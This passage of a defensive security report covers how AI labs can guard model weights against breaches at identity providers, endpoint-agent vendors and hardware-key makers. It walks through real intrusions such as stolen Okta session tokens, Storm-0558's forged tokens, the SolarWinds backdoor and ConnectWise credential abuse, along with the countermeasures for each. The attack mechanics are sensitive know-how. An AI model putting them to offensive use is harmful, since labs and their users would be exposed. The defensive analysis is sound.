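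The link to Google could have done more lasting damage than the stolen session. Okta can be set to accept sign-ins verified by another identity provider, so an attacker who controls both systems can impersonate employees long after the original session has expired. The intruder came back on 2 October and tried to use the link, but 1Password had removed it over the weekend. 1Password (2023) later confirmed that its Google system was unaffected and that nobody had accessed its users' data.

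1Password first suspected malware on the employee's laptop, but a scan found nothing. Okta's activity log seemed to show that nobody at Okta had opened the file before the attack. 1Password had sensibly tested whether downloading a file from a support case left a log entry, and it did, but the intruder had opened the file another way. Okta was misreading the log too, and 1Password wrongly ruled out that the file had been opened at Okta.

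BeyondTrust had stricter controls. Its administrator logged in with FIDO2, the standard behind modern hardware keys, and only computers managed by BeyondTrust could access the administration console. The attack began minutes after the administrator uploaded a HAR file. The console blocked the intruder, who then used the stolen session to create a service account through Okta's programming interface (API), which lets software carry out the same administrative tasks. Help Net Security's *1Password also affected by Okta Support System breach* (2023) reports that BeyondTrust disabled the account before anyone could use it.

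Okta applied different rules to the console and the administration API. According to Cyberint, a security company, API requests made with a session token fall under the customer's global session policy, which tends to be looser than the policy for the console. The requirement for a managed computer protected only the console, and the intruder avoided it by using the API.

BeyondTrust told Okta on 2 October that it suspected Okta had been breached, and waited 17 days for confirmation. Okta sent it some logs, but according to TechTarget they contained discrepancies. BeyondTrust had to rely on its own records to argue that there had been a breach.

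Cloudflare gives less detail about how it spotted the intruder. It says the breach was contained because its production systems control access independently, so an Okta session wasn't enough to enter them. Cloudflare sells products for building such an arrangement, and BeyondTrust sells the tool that raised its alert, so both had a commercial reason to praise the controls they named. The outcome still supports those controls, although someone later entered other internal systems using credentials that Cloudflare had failed to replace after this breach.

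None of the three companies develops frontier AI models. But the same kind of support desk asks a lab's administrators for the same recordings, so a stolen session would probably work the same way at a lab. Whether an attacker could use it to reach model weights depends on how much the research cluster relies on the identity provider alone.

### Making a stolen session less useful

The easiest precaution is to remove session tokens from files before sending them to a vendor. Okta's instructions already warned customers to do this, but Sanabria (2024) observes in *Five Lessons Learned From Okta's Support Site Breach* that few seem to have done so. Cloudflare responded by releasing a free tool that automatically cleans HAR files, which are recordings of browser traffic. A lab can require that every recording be cleaned with such a tool before it is sent, and the administrator can log out after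 making the recording, which should end the recorded session. The tool can miss tokens it doesn't recognise, and it doesn't remove the names, settings and fault descriptions that a support request has to contain.

Shorter sessions for administrators limit how long a stolen token works, and 1Password shortened its own after the attack. A one-hour limit might have helped 1Password if the employee made the recording the evening before, but it would not have helped BeyondTrust, where the attack came within minutes. Very short sessions also make people log in so often that they may stop paying attention to what they are approving. A lab can avoid some of this by giving administrators a separate account for administrative work and keeping only that account's sessions short.

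Another approach is to tie the session to something the thief doesn't have. After the breach, Okta released an option that makes administrators log in again if their network changes. This would probably have stopped the intruder at 1Password, who connected from a rented server in the United States while the employee had been using hotel Wi-Fi. But the option ties the session to a network rather than a device, so a thief on the same network might still get through. Administrators who move between networks will also have to log in more often.

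Binding the session to the device is stronger. The laptop creates a private key that never leaves it and signs each request with that key, so a copied token doesn't work on any other machine. The provider and the application both have to support this, and many applications don't. It also fails if the attacker controls the laptop, because malware can send requests from it. BeyondTrust's experience shows that the rule has to cover the API as well as the pages people see.

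Attackers can also steal sessions from users' computers without breaching the identity provider. ID.nl's *AI-account gehackt via sessietokens* (2026) describes Okta's analysis of a file posted on Telegram in August 2026. Malware had collected the data from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. The file held 561 session tokens for Anthropic accounts, of which 164 had not yet expired. The tokens belonged to users of Anthropic's products, and ID.nl does not link them to Anthropic's staff. The file does show that session tokens for AI services circulate among criminals and that some remain valid after they are stolen.

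Some vendors now look for stolen tokens and end the affected sessions automatically. ExecutiveBiz's *SpyCloud, Okta Expand Identity Threat Defense Partnership* (2026) reports that SpyCloud, which collects stolen data from criminal sources, can pass its findings to Okta, which then logs the user out. SpyCloud claims this takes under five minutes. The method works only if SpyCloud obtains a copy of the token, and an intelligence service that has stolen one for its own use has no reason to sell it.

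Ending the provider's session may also leave the applications' sessions running, because each application issued its own token in step 4. A lab should test the button meant to log someone out everywhere. If the code repository keeps working in a browser that was already open, the lab has to end that session separately.

### Attacks on logins in 2026

Many of the attacks on single sign-on that became public in 2026 targeted employees rather than the provider. TechRadar's *Massive identity theft campaign targeting Okta single sign-on* reported in January that the criminal group Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters was phoning staff at about 100 large companies. The callers sent people to fake login pages that passed on their passwords and codes as they typed. There was no confirmed break-in at the time.

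A group with similar methods had been active since March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Inception Extortion Brand Tied to SSO Vishing Campaign* (2026). Its callers posed as support staff, and most of its fake pages imitated Okta's. By 21 November, a new extortion site linked to the group listed seven victims, though nobody had verified these claims. Okta found that the attackers' software could not get past phishing-resistant logins, such as those using hardware keys. A hardware key remains one of the best protections at step 2 but does nothing at later steps.

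In October 2026 a group calling itself the Department of Peace obtained details of more than 40,000 employees of the US Department of Homeland Security. According to Mint's *$38.4 bn market cap*, the organisation that published the data said it came through Okta's sign-on service. Okta replied that it had no evidence that its data or systems had been compromised. Both statements could be true, because someone who logs in with a stolen employee account can get data through the sign-on service without breaking into Okta.

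As of late November, there appears to be no confirmed public case from 2026 of an intruder taking over an identity provider's login service. WorkOS says the agent that got into its internal tool did not reach logins. The absence of a public case is weak evidence of safety, because a provider can lose control of its most important secret without noticing, as happened to Microsoft in 2023.

### Storm-0558 and the stolen Microsoft key

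In May and June 2023 a hacking group known as Storm-0558 read the email of senior US officials by signing its own login tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up by the US government, wrote the fullest public account, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board described the group as affiliated with China and concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

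The victims included 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China were among them. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft's systems still accepted the stolen key's signature seven years after the company created the key, although it had planned to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft was still replacing the keys for consumer accounts by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the process caused a large outage. It also had no automatic alert for keys that had grown too old.

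The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook mailboxes. Microsoft ran a separate identity system, with separate keys, for businesses and governments. At customers' request, it had begun to publish the keys for both systems at a common address, but the code libraries that applications used to check tokens did not properly distinguish between them. Microsoft's business email service therefore checked that the signature came from a genuine Microsoft key, but not that the key was valid for government accounts. Because of this flaw, someone with the key could open almost any mailbox on the service.

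The group appears to have accessed only email. The Board notes that the key could also have opened other Microsoft applications, as well as other companies' applications that used Microsoft logins and either accepted consumer accounts or made the same mistake in checking tokens. A lab that had built an internal tool with a faulty library might have been exposed even if no password had been stolen and no laptop infected.

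The State Department found the intrusion through its mailbox logs. It had paid for a premium licence that recorded each time an application read a message, and its security staff had written a rule that raised an alert when an unfamiliar application did so. The rule had given false alarms before, but the staff investigated this alert and contacted Microsoft on 16 June 2023. Microsoft at first assumed that someone had stolen credentials or compromised a device, and took ten days to discover that the tokens were forged.

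Other victims lacked this log. The Commerce Department learned of its intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft then turned on the fuller logging, but it could not supply records for the earlier weeks because it had never collected them. Investigators in Britain, like 1Password, looked for the cause on the customer's side. They spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices because they mistakenly thought the intruders had stolen tokens from those devices.

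Microsoft revoked the key in late June and repaired the flaw. In September 2023, it said the group had probably got the key from a file that a computer saved when it crashed. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024, so customers spent those months believing it had found and fixed the problem. When the Board finished its review that month, Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses and still didn't know how the group had got the key.

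In 2021 the same group entered Microsoft's corporate network through the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had acquired. The group copied the engineer's authentication token and used it to log in as the engineer. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion led to the theft of the key, but has no direct evidence.

### What a provider can do to protect its tokens

The Cyber Safety Review Board asked the major US cloud companies how they protect their identity systems and recommended measures that at least one of them already used. The provider controls nearly all of these measures, so a lab's main choice is which provider to buy from. The limits in the last column come from the Board's reservations and from how tokens work.

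| Measure | What it does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recording every token issued and checking against the record | Exposes a forged token, because the provider never issued it | The Board says it cannot cover outside services that rely on the provider's logins |
| Replacing signing keys automatically, for example every month | Makes a stolen key expire soon | An intruder who still has access can steal the next one |
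| A separate signing key for each customer | Confines a stolen key to one customer | The affected customer is still fully exposed |
| Binding tokens to a request or session | Stops a thief from reusing a copied token | Someone with the signing key may be able to forge a token bound to their own device |
| Keeping keys in isolated hardware | Makes a key harder to copy | May be impractical at very large scale |
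| Using the same validation code in all services | Avoids one service checking less carefully than another | A mistake in that code affects all the services |
| Adding secret data to genuine tokens | Makes a crude forgery stand out | A careful attacker may notice the data and copy it |

Several companies had changed their systems after earlier attacks. Google reworked its identity system to keep a record of issued tokens wherever it could. Amazon signs individual requests with narrowly limited keys, which leaves no general-purpose token for a thief to reuse. These descriptions date from 2024 and are based on what the companies told the Board, so a lab should ask what its own provider does now.

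### CVE-2025-55241 and flaws in checking tokens

In July 2025 a security researcher found that, without stealing a signing key, he could impersonate any user at almost any organisation that used Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service for businesses. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) explains that Microsoft's services used an undocumented kind of token to act on behalf of users when communicating with each other. Mollema could obtain one in his own test account. An old programming interface to Entra's directory did not check which customer the token came from, so it accepted the token for other customers too.

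The flaw, CVE-2025-55241, received the maximum severity score of 10. It resembles the error that helped Storm-0558. The affected services accepted a token made in a Microsoft system without confirming that its source had authority over the account.

An attacker could have posed as a Global Admin, the most powerful role in an organisation's Entra account. The attacker could then have created new users, given them any permission and logged in to the organisation's other applications. Global Admins can also grant themselves rights over the organisation's resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. If a lab had stored model weights in Azure under the same Entra account, the attacker might have used the flaw to reach the storage system without access to a researcher's laptop. Other protections on the storage, such as an egress limit, could still have slowed or stopped a theft.

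Customers could not have blocked the attack with Entra's own settings. Its Conditional Access feature lets companies require, for example, a managed computer or a hardware key for certain logins, but the tokens used in the attack bypassed it. They lasted 24 hours, and nobody could cancel them. The victim's logs did not record when someone read directory data. They usually recorded changes, but the entries looked much like ordinary actions by a real administrator.

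Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. In August it added a further block on requesting such tokens for the old interface. Microsoft told customers in September that they did not need to do anything, according to SecurityWeek. It found no sign of abuse in its internal records, and the US government's entry in the official vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), lists only a proof of concept. Microsoft may hold records that customers can't see, but customers had no log to confirm that nobody had read their directories.

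### Protecting a lab against forged tokens

A lab can't stop its identity provider from losing a signing key, and a token signed with that key passes every check an application makes on it. But the lab can set up some of its systems to require something besides a token.

One way to limit the damage from a breached identity provider is for the lab to run its own gateway in front of its code repository and research cluster. The gateway accepts connections only from computers that hold a certificate issued by the lab, and it checks the certificate before the application processes any login token. An attacker abroad who forges a researcher's login would still need one of those computers. Rules like Conditional Access may seem similar to employees, but the identity provider enforces them, so they may fail along with the provider.

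The gateway has to be independent of the identity provider in practice. If it takes its list of approved computers from the provider, an attacker with administrator rights there may add another computer. Similarly, a research cluster that copies its permission groups from the provider will give access to anyone the attacker adds to the right group. Tern could keep the group that can read weights in a separate system and require a second person to approve changes to the group. A fully separate login for weights would add more protection but also more work for staff.

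A gateway also protects only the systems behind it. The attacker in the Entra case would have used Microsoft's own interface on the internet, and a hosted chat or document service generally has its own internet address too. Some of these services can restrict logins to the lab's network, but an attacker with a forged administrator login might be able to remove the restriction. A lab should therefore assume that a forged login could expose research insights in its hosted tools, even if the attacker can't reach the weights.

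The lab can test the validation code in software it builds. Its engineers can send each internal application tokens it should reject: one issued for another company, one for a different application, one that has expired, and one signed with a key meant for consumer accounts. An application that accepts any of them has the same kind of defect that Microsoft's services had. These checks are easier to maintain if the applications share one well-tested library. For software it buys, the lab usually has to rely on the vendor to validate tokens correctly.

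Logs are the other defence, and the most useful ones come from the application that holds the data. An attacker with a forged login token can skip the login page without leaving an entry there, but still has to request the mail from the mail server. After the Storm-0558 intrusion, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency imitated the group's downloads and concluded that the group could not have avoided creating the mailbox records that alerted the State Department. The equivalent at an AI lab is a log of every program and account that reads the model weights from storage.

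The lab can then compare the application's records with the provider's. Zaman and colleagues recommend checking that every session began with a proper login. If the code repository shows activity from a researcher but the identity provider has no record of her login, someone may have forged her token. The comparison is complicated by sessions that can last for days and by providers that sometimes deliver their logs late. It also fails if the intruder can add false entries to the provider's logs.

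The lab should copy these records to storage that neither the provider nor its own identity administrators can alter, and keep them long enough to investigate a breach discovered late. The Board recommended that cloud companies keep customers' access logs for at least six months by default, at no extra charge. Someone also has to analyse the records. The Board heard that few organisations analysed the mailbox log in detail and smaller ones would struggle to do so. The State Department's rule drew on three years of experience with unusual access to its mailboxes, and it worked because someone followed up an alert that could easily have been another false alarm.

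## Controlling endpoint agents and remote-management tools

A gateway that accepts only the lab's own computers does not stop someone who already controls one of them. Makers of endpoint agents and remote-management tools have much of that control by design. Remote-management tools need the same high privileges as endpoint agents so that IT staff can install software and repair machines from a distance.

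Security software also tends to be exempt from checks that apply to other programs. Administrators often exclude an agent's folders from scans by other security products, because two products that inspect each other can slow or crash a machine. They may also let the agent's encrypted traffic leave the network without inspection. An intruder who controls the agent benefits from both exemptions, and analysts may not find it odd that a security program reads a lot of files. Even a tool that only scans code can give intruders access. The chain of breaches that reached Mercor began with a compromised scanner.

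### Four channels between vendor and machine

A lab can control an agent more precisely by treating the connection to its vendor as four channels.

| Channel | Normal use | What an intruder could do with it | Documented failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software updates | Replace the agent's program | Run malicious code with the agent's privileges | SolarWinds, 2020 |
| Detection-content updates | Tell the installed program what new attacks look like | Crash machines, or make the agent ignore an attack | CrowdStrike, July 2024 (an accident) |
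| Remote commands | Isolate, repair or investigate a machine | Open files and run programs | BeyondTrust, December 2024 |
| Data sent back to the vendor | Analyse activity and raise alerts | Read files and passwords, and study the lab's defences | CrowdStrike insider, 2025 (limited to screenshots, according to the company) |

One product may use all four channels, and turning off one leaves the others open. For example, a lab that disables remote commands is still exposed to a malicious software update, which could turn remote commands back on.

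### SolarWinds and the poisoned update

Organisations use SolarWinds' Orion program to monitor and manage the devices on their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruders practised inserting code into Orion in October 2019 and planted a backdoor in the versions released between March and June 2020.

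The attackers inserted the backdoor while SolarWinds' automated system was turning the source code into a finished program. The stored source code never changed, so anyone reviewing it would have found nothing wrong. The finished update carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded a version containing the backdoor, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. SolarWinds had an interest in a low number and based its estimate on a sample of internet address lookups, but SecurityWeek reports a similar US government count of roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies. Both counts are well under 1% of the customers who downloaded the backdoor.

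This gap is little comfort to an AI lab, because the intruders chose their targets from thousands of possible victims, and a spy agency interested in AI would probably make a lab one of its first choices.

Some customers who installed the backdoor were still safe because their SolarWinds Orion servers had no internet access, and the backdoor had to contact the intruders' servers for instructions. A lab can get much of this protection by letting each management server connect only to the few addresses it needs. The protection is weaker if the intruders control one of those addresses, as they might after breaching the vendor's cloud service.

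SolarWinds later began building its software in three separate environments with different credentials and comparing the results. A lab can ask the maker of its endpoint agent whether it does the same. The comparison would expose code that someone inserted in one environment, but not malicious code in the source, which would appear in all three builds.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024

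At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a content update to the Windows version of Falcon, its endpoint agent. CrowdStrike (2024) describes it as a routine update to collect data on possible new attack techniques. The update made more than 8 million computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again before they could download the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand.

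The Hacker News (2024) traces the crash to new content that referred to 21 inputs when Falcon's code supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read memory it should not have accessed. Falcon runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error stops the whole computer. The file had passed CrowdStrike's checking software, and The Stack notes that earlier content of the same type had worked.

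Customers could already choose to stay one or two versions behind on the Falcon program. That setting did not cover content updates, so customers who used it received the faulty file at the same time as everyone else.

By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows agents were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file. Training clusters normally run Linux, so this fault would probably not have affected them, but it could have disabled any Windows computers that staff used to administer the clusters.

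No attacker was involved, but an intruder who controlled the same channel could reach as many machines just as quickly. The intruder might not be able to do as much as with a software update, because content is data that the agent reads, and running code through it would generally require a flaw in the agent. Making the agent overlook a particular malicious program might not require a flaw.

### BeyondTrust and the US Treasury

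BeyondTrust's Remote Support lets help-desk staff see and control a user's computer. In late 2024, a year after the Okta breach, intruders stole a key that BeyondTrust used to secure the hosted version of the service. They used the key to take control of workstations at the US Treasury and read unclassified documents.

BeyondTrust noticed unusual activity on 2 December and told the Treasury on 8 December. The Treasury disclosed the breach on 30 December, and the US government blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state. BeyondTrust counted 17 affected customers. The stolen key belonged to BeyondTrust, so the Treasury could not have guarded or replaced it and could only have limited which computers the service could control.

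Microsoft described the same method in March 2025. It found that Silk Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group, was using keys stolen from IT suppliers, including companies that manage privileged accounts, to enter their customers' systems. SC Media's *Microsoft reveals Silk Typhoon supply chain attack* reports that the group reset administrator accounts, created new users and deleted logs on customers' devices. A lab that keeps its logs only on the machine under attack may therefore lose them.

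Criminals use remote-management tools too. The Record reports that in 2021 the ransomware gang REvil attacked a tool made by Kaseya, compromising 60 direct customers and then around 1,500 businesses that those customers served. The 60 customers ran the management servers themselves. Running such a server in-house protects a lab from a breach of the vendor's cloud, but the lab must then fix flaws in the server before attackers find them.

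### ConnectWise Cloud Backup in 2026

A vendor can have similar power without installing anything on a laptop. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup, formerly SkyKick, copies a company's email, files and chats from Microsoft 365 so they can be restored later. An administrator at each customer gives the application permission to read and write this data, and the application then signs in without a user present. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) explains that one credential worked at every customer that had given permission.

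In October 2026 attackers obtained that credential, and ConnectWise has not explained how. Hardware keys could not have stopped them, because the application signs in as itself without anyone approving the login. On 15 October the attackers moved from one customer's account to the next every few seconds. Huntress, a security company that monitors many of these accounts, confirmed unauthorised access at 162 organisations. It later found sign-in attempts at nearly 1,000 organisations, of which more than 300 succeeded.

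Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, its name for the China-aligned group that used ARTEX. Microsoft's figure of 2,250 organisations counts attempts to sign in, not breaches. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) also reports Microsoft's warning that a successful sign-in does not prove that anyone took data.

The group's password guessing failed completely. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports more than 151,000 failed guesses against 327 accounts at eight organisations. With four stolen application credentials, however, the group signed in more than 200 times in under four minutes. Singh says the sign-ins at ConnectWise's customers ran at 2,900 attempts a minute, but Tom's Hardware gives that as the peak rate of password guessing, which fits the other figures better.

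At one organisation, a ConnectWise application made itself a global administrator. Within about five minutes it had added new credentials to two other trusted applications, one of which was Huntress's own security product. The new credentials were valid until 2028, so the attackers could have returned after ConnectWise cancelled the credential they had stolen. Huntress has since found and removed the credential added to its application.

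Huntress also saw ConnectWise applications give themselves administrator roles at about 50 organisations. It suspects most of this was ConnectWise's normal automation, though ConnectWise has not confirmed it. If a vendor's software routinely does this, analysts may learn to dismiss the alert that would reveal an attack.

A lab could have noticed other signs. The real backup service signed in from Microsoft's cloud, while the attackers used a commercial hosting company. The attackers also signed in as several applications from a single source, a pattern Help Net Security recommends looking for. ConnectWise could not see into its customers' accounts or tell them whether anyone had entered, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026).

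Huntress saw separate attempts against 16 organisations in fields such as national security and trade. These failed, mostly because the organisations did not use ConnectWise. A lab can take an equivalent precaution by refusing such broad permissions where it can and removing those left over from products it no longer uses. If it still needs backups, it can run the backup software itself, but then has to maintain it.

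### The CrowdStrike insider of 2025

An outsider may not need to break into a vendor if someone who works there will sell access. In November 2025 the criminal group Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters published screenshots of CrowdStrike's internal dashboards and claimed to have hacked the company through another vendor. CrowdStrike said that an insider had shared pictures of his screen. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Insider Helped Hackers Falsely Claim System Breach* reports that CrowdStrike had dismissed him.

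The hackers said they had agreed to pay $25,000 for access to CrowdStrike's network, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. But according to Expert Insights' *CrowdStrike Fires Insider After Screenshots Sold To Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters*, they claimed to have paid for screenshots and single sign-on cookies, a form of session token. CrowdStrike denied that anyone had breached its systems, and there is no public evidence that the insider gave the hackers access to a customer's computers.

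The price is still informative because it is a fortieth of the $1 million budget that RAND gives an OC3 attacker, such as a crime syndicate. An insider with access to customers' machines might charge more, but a lab should ask its vendor how many employees can send commands to those machines and whether a second employee has to approve each command.

### Delaying updates

A lab can install each update on a small group of test machines before the rest receive it. This is a good defence against accidents. The CrowdStrike fault appeared almost at once, so a two-hour delay would have protected every computer outside the test group. Staged updates are a weak defence against a patient attacker, however. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, and nobody exposed it publicly until December 2020.

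The risk of delaying an update depends on the channel. A content update may describe an attack that the vendor discovered that morning, and if a lab waits a week to install it, the lab's endpoint agent might miss that attack in the meantime. Attackers can now move quickly, and Help Net Security describes an AI agent that went from searching for leaked passwords to stealing data in five minutes. Delaying content updates by an hour or two is a reasonable compromise for laptops that staff use for email and browsing all day. New versions of the endpoint agent's program can usually wait several days, unless they fix a flaw that attackers are already using.

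After the outage, CrowdStrike promised customers more control over when and where content updates arrive. Delaying updates helps when the vendor makes a mistake, but it may not help if an intruder takes over the vendor's servers, because those servers may also enforce the delay. A lab that wants protection in both cases needs its own update server that holds each file until the lab releases it. Not every agent will support this, so the lab should check before buying one.

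### Restricting remote commands

Many endpoint agents include a remote shell, which lets analysts run commands on a distant computer to examine a suspicious program or collect evidence without fetching the machine. The attacker at Uber used the company's own portal, so a lab has to worry about its own administrators' accounts as well as the vendor's.

The case for forbidding remote shells is clearest on machines that hold weights or can authorise access to them. An intruder with a shell on one of these machines might not need to break through the storage system's access controls, because the machine already has the necessary permissions. But a ban also takes the shell away from the lab's analysts, who may have to disconnect a server and examine a copy of its disk if they suspect an intrusion. That could stop a training run or make a product slower for users. The lab can reduce the disruption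 by keeping an emergency login that works without the agent and requires two people to open.

The lab also needs to know whether turning the shell off removes it or only hides it. If the vendor's servers can turn it back on, the restriction will stop a careless analyst but perhaps not an intruder at the vendor. A version of the agent without the shell is safer, provided that the vendor can't add the shell back in an update.

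A command to isolate a machine from the network poses less risk to secrecy and can stop a theft in progress. But an intruder could isolate every computer at once and lock out the lab's staff. Some labs may prefer to require a second approval for commands that affect more than, say, 20 machines. That would slow the response to fast-spreading malware, so the threshold should be well above the number of machines an analyst normally isolates in a day.

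### Managing the research cluster separately

In many companies, one console controls the agents on both laptops and servers, so someone who steals an administrator's login can reach all of those machines. A lab can instead give its research cluster a separate console with its own administrators and credentials.

Separate consoles would limit an attack like the one on Uber, but if they come from the same vendor, a breach of that vendor may compromise both. In the ConnectWise attack, a single credential gave access to hundreds of unrelated companies. It would have given access to two accounts belonging to one lab just as easily if both had approved the application. To protect against this, the lab needs a different vendor for the cluster or management software that it runs on its own servers.

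Managing laptops and the cluster through separate consoles makes attacks harder to follow. Suppose an intruder takes over a Tern researcher's laptop on Monday and uses her login on the cluster on Wednesday. An analyst with one console might see both events on the same screen, but if there are two consoles, somebody has to connect the events. Tern could send the logs from both systems to a store that analysts can search but that can't issue commands to either system. It would still have two products to configure and two sets of alerts to answer, and a small security team might do both jobs badly.

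### Whether weight servers should run an agent

One reason to keep endpoint agents is that most attackers get in without breaching a security vendor. They steal passwords, trick employees or exploit unpatched software. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack by a group it calls Storm-2949 that began with a compromised identity and ended with data taken from the victim's production systems in the cloud. Removing an endpoint agent would not prevent such an attack and could make it harder to detect.

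SolarWinds came to a similar view after its breach, hiring CrowdStrike, installing its Falcon software and strengthening the protection on its computers, although it had just seen what an attacker could do with trusted software. The ConnectWise attack supports both sides, because Huntress could tell customers about intrusions that ConnectWise was unable to see, but the attackers had put a credential in Huntress's application to keep their access.

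The case for removing endpoint agents is strongest for servers that store or run the weights. A takeover there would do the most damage, and an agent adds less protection than it does on a laptop because nobody reads email or installs browser extensions on a weight server. The server runs a short list of known programs, so the lab can block everything else and investigate any exception. The lab can also rebuild the server regularly from an image (a complete copy of its approved software) rather than rely on an agent to clean up an infection.

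Removing the agent leaves gaps. If an attacker exploits a flaw in an approved program without starting a new one, a good endpoint agent might recognise the attack from the program's behaviour. Logs from the storage system would show that the program had read the weights, but perhaps not that an attacker was directing it. The lab would need engineers to write its own detection rules and keep them current, a job whose cost CrowdStrike and its competitors spread across thousands of customers.

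As a compromise, a lab can run a minimal agent that records activity and sends it to a server inside the lab. The agent accepts no remote commands, and the lab updates it only when rebuilding the system image. The operating system's built-in logging can do some of this without another vendor. If the lab wants a vendor to analyse the records, it can remove file contents and passwords before sending them.

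The lab should also cap the total data that its servers send by this route. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and Tern lets each server send 1 gigabyte of security records a day. An intruder would need 2,000 days to send the weights from one server, but only 20 days from 100 servers. A shared cap of 5 gigabytes a day would raise that to 400 days. An attack produces unusually many records, so the server inside the lab should store whatever exceeds the cap instead of discarding it.

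Tern might apply these choices in the following policy. The delays are illustrative, and a lab with more staff to test updates could shorten them.

| Machines | Software updates | Content updates | Remote commands | Data sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff laptops | Three days after the test group | One hour after the test group | Isolation; remote shell with a second person's approval | Activity records and suspicious files, to the vendor |
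| Cluster administration machines | Two weeks after the test group | Four hours after the test group | Isolation only | Activity records only, to the vendor |
| Weight servers | Only in a tested image | Only in a tested image | None through the agent | To Tern's own log store |

The middle row is the weak point because an administrator's computer still runs a vendor's agent. An intruder at that vendor may be able to wait until the administrator logs in to a weight server and then use the open session, in which case keeping the agent off the weight servers would achieve little. Tern therefore also has to ensure that no administrator can copy the weights without approval from a second person, whose machine runs a different vendor's agent.

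## Managing hardware keys, certificates and code signing

When a second person at Tern approves a copy of the weights, a signature from her hardware key shows that the approval is hers. A certificate lets her browser verify that the approval page is genuine, and a code signature lets the weight servers verify that their software image is the approved one. Each check depends on a secret number that only one party should have. A lab can judge how much it depends on a vendor here by asking who else holds each secret or could work it out.

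### Codes and keys

Older login devices display a code that changes every minute or so. RSA's SecurID, the best-known product of this kind, computes the code from the current time and a 128-bit secret called a seed, as Sophos' *RSA compromise* explains. The user types the code, usually with a PIN, and the customer's login server repeats the calculation with its own copy of the seed. A correct code is meant to prove that the user has the device, but anyone who knows the seed can produce one.

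The customer's server always has a copy of the seed. The manufacturer, which put the seed in the device, may also keep a copy in case the customer loses its own. Authenticator apps that show six-digit codes have a similar weakness, except that the identity provider usually creates and stores the seed.

A FIDO key generates a new key pair for each site where its owner registers it. The site receives the public key, which a thief cannot use to log in. The private key stays in the device, so the manufacturer has no list of private keys for an intruder to steal.

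Passkeys are also FIDO credentials, but phones and password managers often copy them between a person's devices through Apple, Google or another company. These companies encrypt the copies so that they can't normally read them, but a thief who gets through account recovery may be able to add a new device and receive the passkeys. A lab can require staff who can reach the model weights to use keys that stay in one physical device.

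### The RSA SecurID theft

On 17 March 2011 RSA, then a division of the storage company EMC, announced that intruders had taken information about SecurID. According to SiliconANGLE (2011), 30,000 organisations were using about 40 million SecurID devices. In its open letter to customers, RSA said it was confident that the information did not allow a successful direct attack on them, but warned that it could weaken SecurID as part of a broader attack. The letter did not mention seeds, but Darknet (2011) relays an Ars Technica report, based on unnamed sources, that the intruders had taken some. RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said the company had withheld details to avoid showing the hackers how to continue.

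Customers had to decide what to do without knowing what the intruders had taken. The security company SecureWorks, whose analysis is now on Sophos' website, advised them to assume that the intruders had the seeds and a record of which customer used each one. Even without that record, an intruder who observed a few codes might be able to tell which seed produced them.

Bellovin (2011), in *The RSA SecurID Problem*, considered why a vendor would keep its customers' secret seeds. A vendor can encrypt a backup that it rarely needs and store it offline. If there is always some customer who needs the data, keeping it offline is much harder, and the vendor has to trade secrecy against availability. A customer who asks for its backed-up seeds must also prove its identity, and the secrets used for that proof form another database that could be stolen.

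On 2 June, 11 weeks after the announcement, RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin, a large US defence contractor. Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack* quotes Lockheed as saying it detected and stopped the intrusion. Lockheed replaced 45,000 SecurID devices, reset every user's password and added another layer of security to its remote login. In October, Coviello told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he knew of only this one attack using information from RSA, and that the target had reported it as unsuccessful (*Written Testimony*, 2011). Both companies had reasons to play down the damage, and neither published enough detail for outsiders to check their accounts.

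Security analysts disagreed about who was at fault. ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* reports that Rick Moy of the testing company NSS Labs argued that Lockheed had more than two months to replace its devices. Another analyst, quoted by Dark Reading, blamed RSA for not telling customers enough to protect themselves. RSA offered replacements only after the attack on Lockheed, mainly to customers protecting intellectual property and corporate networks. An AI lab would have been in that group, but also an obvious target during the 11 weeks before the offer. A lab that still uses codes anywhere should be able to replace the devices without waiting for the vendor to admit losing the seeds.

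### EUCLEAK

A flaw in a FIDO security key may let an attacker work out the customer's private keys, even though the manufacturer doesn't hold them. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab showed how to do this with a widely used family of YubiKeys, Yubico's hardware keys, in an attack he called EUCLEAK.

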